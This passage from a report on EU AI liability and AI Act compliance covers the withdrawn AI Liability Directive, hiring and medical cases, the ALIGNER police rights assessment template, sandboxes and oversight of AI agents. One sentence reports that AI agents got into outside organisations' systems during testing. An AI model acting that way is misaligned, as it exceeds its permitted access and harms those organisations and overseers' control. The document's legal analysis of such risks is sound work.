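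The AI Liability Directive would have changed little here, because it excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in those without AI. Schollaert and De Bruyne disagree. They give the example of a driver whose car wrongly reports that the road is not icy, and fear that the exclusion would encourage people to follow such advice uncritically. They wanted the directive to cover these cases too.

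The Commission's reasoning works for a claim against the radiologist, whom a court can question about the decision. It is much weaker for a claim against the developer, because the patient would still have to find out why the software failed. The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive now address much of that problem.

### A rejected job application

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant because it treats a two-year career break as a lack of experience, and no recruiter looks at the application.

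The applicant has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, however bad the software is, because the directive does not compensate for the income and opportunity she lost. Distress would count only if it amounted to a medically recognised injury.

She has to sue the employer or the provider under other rules. If she took the break to care for a child, she may have a claim for sex discrimination. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts may be hard to get. In Meister (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. The GDPR also gives her a right to compensation if the automated rejection broke its rules and caused her damage.

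If the software made a mistake unrelated to any protected characteristic, equality law does not help her. She can still bring a fault claim under national law, but she must show what the employer or provider did wrong, that this led to her rejection, and that she suffered a loss as a result. If the provider never tested the software on people with career breaks, for example, she is unlikely to know. Even if she finds out, another candidate might have got the job anyway, which makes her claim harder to prove.

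The withdrawn directive would have helped the rejected job applicant much more than the patient. Hiring software is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so a court could have ordered the employer and the provider to disclose evidence about it. If the provider had withheld its test records, the court could have presumed a breach of duty, and then that the breach had caused the rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection harmed her. The Commission had presented the directive as a way to help people whom recruitment software discriminates against.

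She could easily have missed out on this benefit, though. If a recruiter had read the software's recommendation and then rejected her, the exclusion for advice would probably have applied. Many of the duties she could have relied on also don't start until December 2027.

### The withdrawal and the calls for new rules

The AI Liability Directive never had much support among governments. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a law-firm note, describes diplomats as indifferent and reports doubts that the directive was needed once product liability covered software. The European Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, according to the file history in the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Mason Hayes & Curran, *AI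 Liability*, 2025), and it formally withdrew it that October. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble.

De Bruyne and Ooms's chapter came out five days before the announcement, so it treats the proposal as still pending. Schollaert returned to the subject in a 2026 journal article, listed by the University of Antwerp, on Belgium's new fault rules. With the directive gone, national law governs harms outside product liability. The article finds Belgian law unclear here, and lawyers disagree about whether violating someone's right is a fault or a form of damage. If it is a fault, the job applicant must still prove that the violation harmed one of her interests.

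The debate reopened in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, said the incidents had exposed gaps in the law, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* reported that Voss had already called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive a "strategic mistake" in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended its decision when lawmakers asked for the directive back. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintained that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

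The parties that support the Commission are divided over AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member arguing for new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability already covers exploding chargers, and it now covers software as well.

A better argument against reviving the old text is that it did too little. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that the directive left fault, causation and damage to national law, so it did not solve the problem of finding someone at fault when a black-box system causes harm. This agrees with much of what De Bruyne and colleagues had said. Andreas Schwab, another member of the Parliament, wanted to see how the AI Act worked before adding liability rules. That was reasonable in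 early 2025, but the delay to the high-risk rules means waiting until at least 2028 for useful evidence.

Virkkunen's argument is weaker because the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and does not decide who pays for it. The Product Liability Directive works well for physical injuries, but it offers almost nothing to the job applicant, or to a company that an AI agent hacks during a test. Only natural persons can claim under it, and a system still in testing may not yet be on the market. The company would have to prove fault under national law. The 2022 proposal would have let it ask for a presumption of causation, but courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent may not be one. A new proposal would therefore need wider disclosure rules than the one the Commission withdrew.

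## Can organisations apply the Act's requirements in practice?

Even when lawyers agree on what an article of the AI Act means, a company or a police force may not know what to write down, who should write it or how much is enough. CiTiP researchers deal with these questions at a Flemish advice centre and in research projects.

### Advice for Flemish organisations

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society informs companies, public bodies, policymakers and the public in Flanders and Belgium about the legal side of AI. CiTiP's Thomas Gils and Wannes Ooms work there, according to *Navigating the EU AI Act*, KU Leuven's programme for a one-day course they taught with five colleagues in February 2025. Gils previously worked at an international law firm, and Ooms was an in-house lawyer in the semiconductor industry.

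Much of the advice comes as short guides. One of them, Knowledge Centre Data & Society's timeline of August 2026, covers the postponed deadlines and also lists a new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with another purpose if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator therefore has to check its safeguards now, a year before the high-risk rules start. According to the same guide, AI in machinery now has to meet only the machinery sector's own safety rules. Providers and deployers of any AI system may also use sensitive personal data to detect bias, if nothing else works and they protect the data.

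Another guide, Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, explains the AI literacy duty that has applied under Article 4 of the Act since February 2025, including how to meet it, who enforces it and what the penalties are. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as possible, that people working with AI on their behalf knew enough about it. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures that support the development of this knowledge. The guide describes this as a duty of effort, with no fixed level to reach and no obligation to test staff. For example, a town hall whose clerks draft letters with a chatbot could comply by offering training that suits their work and experience.

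This interpretation fits the new text, but the timeline exaggerates the change. It says the old duty was to guarantee sufficient literacy, although the old article already said "as far as possible". The literacy guide also warns that deployers of high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to competent people. That separate duty starts in December 2027, and a general course on AI is unlikely to satisfy it.

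Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *Tool* sets out, in three steps, the transparency duties for chatbots and for AI-made text and images. The Knowledge Centre's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* describes how it worked with UNESCO's AI ethics team and the AI experts of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency, to develop a shared vision of AI governance for the Flemish administration. Such work can show what officials will accept as a common approach, but it doesn't test whether they can comply with a particular article of the Act.

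### Trying out a rule on paper

Policy prototyping comes closer to such a test. People draft or use the documents a legal rule would require, and researchers report what goes wrong. Gils runs the Knowledge Centre's prototyping and has recently worked on the Act's transparency requirements, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Thomas Gils*.

The method was already in use while the Act was a draft. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) presents an exercise that the Meta-backed programme ran with two Estonian ministries in June and July 2022. Open Loop brings together companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups to try out rules before lawmakers adopt them. Meta's support is a reason for caution, since the company had a commercial interest in the Act's final form.

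Prototyping can reveal problems that a lawyer who only reads the Act is unlikely to notice, for example in its rule on instructions for use. Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers information about accuracy, known risks and human oversight. In a prototyping exercise, a software firm might write these instructions for a recruitment tool, and personnel managers would then explain when they would overrule the tool. The managers might not find the error rate, or might wrongly think it applies to every group of applicants. Researchers can then ask whether the firm wrote the instructions badly or the article requires the wrong information.

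The results of prototyping depend heavily on who takes part. Firms that volunteer probably know more about the law than those that don't, and they risk no fine for a poor draft. An exercise on a draft law also needs repeating once the wording changes. Prototyping therefore gives good evidence about which wording is confusing, but much weaker evidence about how many firms will comply.

### What lawyers do in a technology project

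In EU-funded projects, CiTiP usually serves as the law and ethics partner. Its lawyers work out which laws apply to a planned system, turn them into requirements for the engineers, and advise on the use of data.

Organisations also have to establish when the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Engineers who run a hospital triage tool on old patient records are outside the Act, but they may come within it once the tool starts advising nurses about patients in the waiting room.

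This boundary is important for FAITH, a project on trust in AI that Jan De Bruyne has worked on since January 2024. Its full title on researchportal.be includes the phrase "large-scale pilots in critical domains". De Bruyne's list also includes THEMIS 5.0, a project on decisions that people and AI make together, which began in October 2023. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), which THEMIS 5.0 published on the day the new ban took effect, discusses what the amended Act means for research projects.

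Both projects are still running. Pilots can show whether people understand a system and rely on it sensibly. They can show whether the Act's requirements are workable only if the partners also record how they applied each requirement, how long that took and what they changed as a result.

### A rights assessment for police AI

CiTiP's best-documented project is ALIGNER, which ran until September 2024 and brought together police, researchers, industry and civil society to discuss AI in policing. It produced the ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (AFRIA), a pair of templates for police forces that will have to carry out a FRIA. CiTiP researcher Casaburo (2024), writing with Irina Marsh of the British firm CBRNE Ltd, explains how the templates work.

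ALIGNER surveyed people in law enforcement online in summer 2022. Of the respondents, 22% did not use AI at work and another 30% used it very little. When asked why, 76% mentioned social, legal or ethical difficulties, and the other 24% named practical ones such as procurement or a lack of data. The survey supports the case for legal guidance, but it came before the templates, so it is not evidence that they work.

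Each assessment covers one AI system and either one purpose or several connected purposes. The force carries it out before first use and updates it when the system or its use changes. Casaburo and Marsh recommend a team with legal, technical and operational expertise. Their example is a tool that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime. The table below applies both templates to such a tool, with invented entries in the last column.

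| Part of the form | What it contains | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary information | the system, its purpose, when and where the force will use it, on whom, and who assesses it | weekly scores for people on bail in one city |
| Challenge | a printed list of features that could harm a right | there is no explanation that a suspect could contest |
| Evaluation | whether and how the problem applies, with reasons | the supplier provides only a number |
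| Estimated risk level | impact and likelihood, combined in a matrix | major impact, likely |
| Minimum standard | a printed governance measure, linked to the problem | officers can trace the factors behind a score |
| Additional mitigation measures | how the force applies the standard and why this lowers the risk | the supplier lists the factors, and defence lawyers can see them |
| Final assessment | the risk level after these measures | major impact, unlikely |
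| Responsible department and timeline | who will act, and by when | the IT department, before first use |

The rows from "Challenge" to "Estimated risk level" belong to the template on rights. Its four sections cover fair trial and the presumption of innocence, equality, freedom of expression, and privacy and data protection. Casaburo and Marsh chose these as the rights police AI is most likely to affect. Freedom of assembly has no section of its own, which is a noticeable gap for a force that wants to use facial recognition at demonstrations.

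The remaining rows belong to the governance template. Its seven sections follow an EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability.

The risk matrix is the weakest part. It combines five levels of impact with five of likelihood to rate a risk as low, limited, serious or critical. A risk is "likely" if it will probably occur in most or many circumstances, and "almost certain" if it will occur in many or most, so two careful teams could easily rate the same tool differently. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests, more broadly, that the Act may push AI researchers towards reproducible ways of measuring risk.

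The force in the example also has to check whether its tool is legal, which no risk score can determine. The Act bans some predictions of individual crime, so this check has to come before the force considers how to make the tool safer.

### Did any police force test it?

Police forces have apparently used ALIGNER's work, but there is no good evidence of how well the assessment performed. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement*, the project's final report published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, mentions that "several law enforcement agencies" and other research projects have used the results to check AI technologies against the Act. It does not name any force, describe a completed assessment or give figures.

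ALIGNER consulted more than 60 experts on its two advisory boards and held eight workshops, one of which covered the legal and ethical side of police AI, with a focus on the Act. The same report describes another output, a classification of AI-supported crime, as "empirically validated against the needs of end users", but does not say this of the AFRIA. A useful trial would have several police forces assess the same system with the AFRIA, compare their scores, and record whether any of them changed or abandoned a purchase.

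The report also calls the AFRIA the first and only template for police AI. Others were working on general templates at the time. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out key elements for a model, and Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. The AFRIA will probably remain useful longest as a list of problems specific to policing, which a police force could use alongside the official questionnaire.

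### Box-ticking and conflicts of interest

A force that has already chosen a tool has an incentive to fill in the form quickly and favourably. *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a text on practical tools for protecting rights, warns that nobody can automate compliance with fundamental rights, because each use needs to be examined separately. It accepts, however, that assessments can be systematic.

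Casaburo and Marsh tried to prevent careless answers. The force must give reasons when it decides that a listed problem doesn't apply. Where possible, the template also words the problems negatively ("There is no…") to counter people's tendency to agree with statements on a form.

These precautions work less well when a force wants a particular answer. The force can lower its final risk score by counting measures it only plans to introduce. The recommended team does not include the people the tool will score, and even a "critical" rating only informs the force's decision. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, a guide from a civil society organisation, traces such assessments partly to the duty of companies to identify, assess and mitigate the harm they may cause. By that standard, completing the form achieves little unless the force acts on the results.

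Even so, a template is better than none, because it makes the force commit to specific answers that a supervisor, a judge or a defence lawyer can then challenge. The AFRIA would be more convincing if it counted planned measures only once they were in place, and if someone outside the force checked the scores.

The conflict of interest in assessing a partner's technology is a smaller problem for ALIGNER, because its main outputs were assessment methods, recommendations and a research roadmap. CORDIS's *A roadmap for AI technology in law enforcement* reports nine policy recommendations, including better training for officers, and 19 areas for further research. But ALIGNER set out to strengthen policing with AI, so it was unlikely to conclude that police should not use it.

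The conflict is more serious in projects built around pilots, such as FAITH. Having lawyers in the project is useful because they can get a design changed while that is still easy, whereas an outside reviewer often sees only the finished system. But their approval is still advice from a colleague, and an independent body should check the result before anyone relies on it.

### Sandboxes and AI agents

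A regulatory sandbox can provide some of that outside scrutiny. A company that joins one agrees a plan with the authority and receives a report at the end, which it can use to help show compliance. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act for that testing, but it remains liable for any harm to others.

CiTiP has a research project on sandboxes, which Peggy Valcke lists under the subtitle "Reconciling Anticipatory Regulation and Legal Certainty". These two aims conflict because an authority uses a sandbox to learn about new technology before settling its view, while a company joins to find out what the law requires. If the authority later changes its mind, or another country's authority disagrees, the company may have built its product around the wrong answer. CiTiP's Alexandra Papageorgiou taught about sandboxes in the 2025 course. This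 work is legal research and teaching, so evidence of whether sandboxes help will have to come from the companies and authorities that use them.

The Act's requirements are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. People must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, monitor it and stop it. This is easier when a system gives one recommendation at a time than when an agent sends emails, changes files and calls other software before anyone checks. CiTiP researcher Abdullah Elbi studies human oversight of agents under the Act in AIRA, a project funded by imec, according to his CPDP page.

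In other legal scholarship, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the ways an agent can affect the outside world. This advice also makes sense for AIRA's subject, because a supervisor can't be expected to stop an action that nobody knew the agent could take. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether real supervisors can keep up, because legal analysis can't show this.

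### Medical devices and security logs

Makers of AI medical devices must comply with both the Act and the EU's existing medical device rules. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, an EU expert body, issued answers to common questions (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The answers cover risk, conformity assessment and changes that manufacturers plan in advance (Al-Faruque, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*, 2025).

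That October, Marie Kohoutova and a co-author argued on CiTiP's blog that the answers left important gaps, and made recommendations for the next version. They analysed the law and did not study manufacturers. The case for new guidance is stronger now, because the Omnibus allows limits on some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. Manufacturers need to know which requirements will remain, and guidance from 2025 could not have covered this.

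Eyup Kun expects the Act's mandatory logs to help security teams recognise attacks specific to AI and share information about threats, according to CiTiP's summary of Kun's post. For instance, if a credit-scoring system suddenly received thousands of almost identical applications, the log might reveal someone probing the model for weaknesses.

Security analysts could plausibly use the logs that the Act requires to detect attacks, but this is untested. The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system, and they may not contain the details an analyst needs. They can also include personal data, so a company would need a legal ground under the GDPR to analyse or share them. A fair test would plant simulated attacks in a system that keeps only the required logs and count how many the analysts find.
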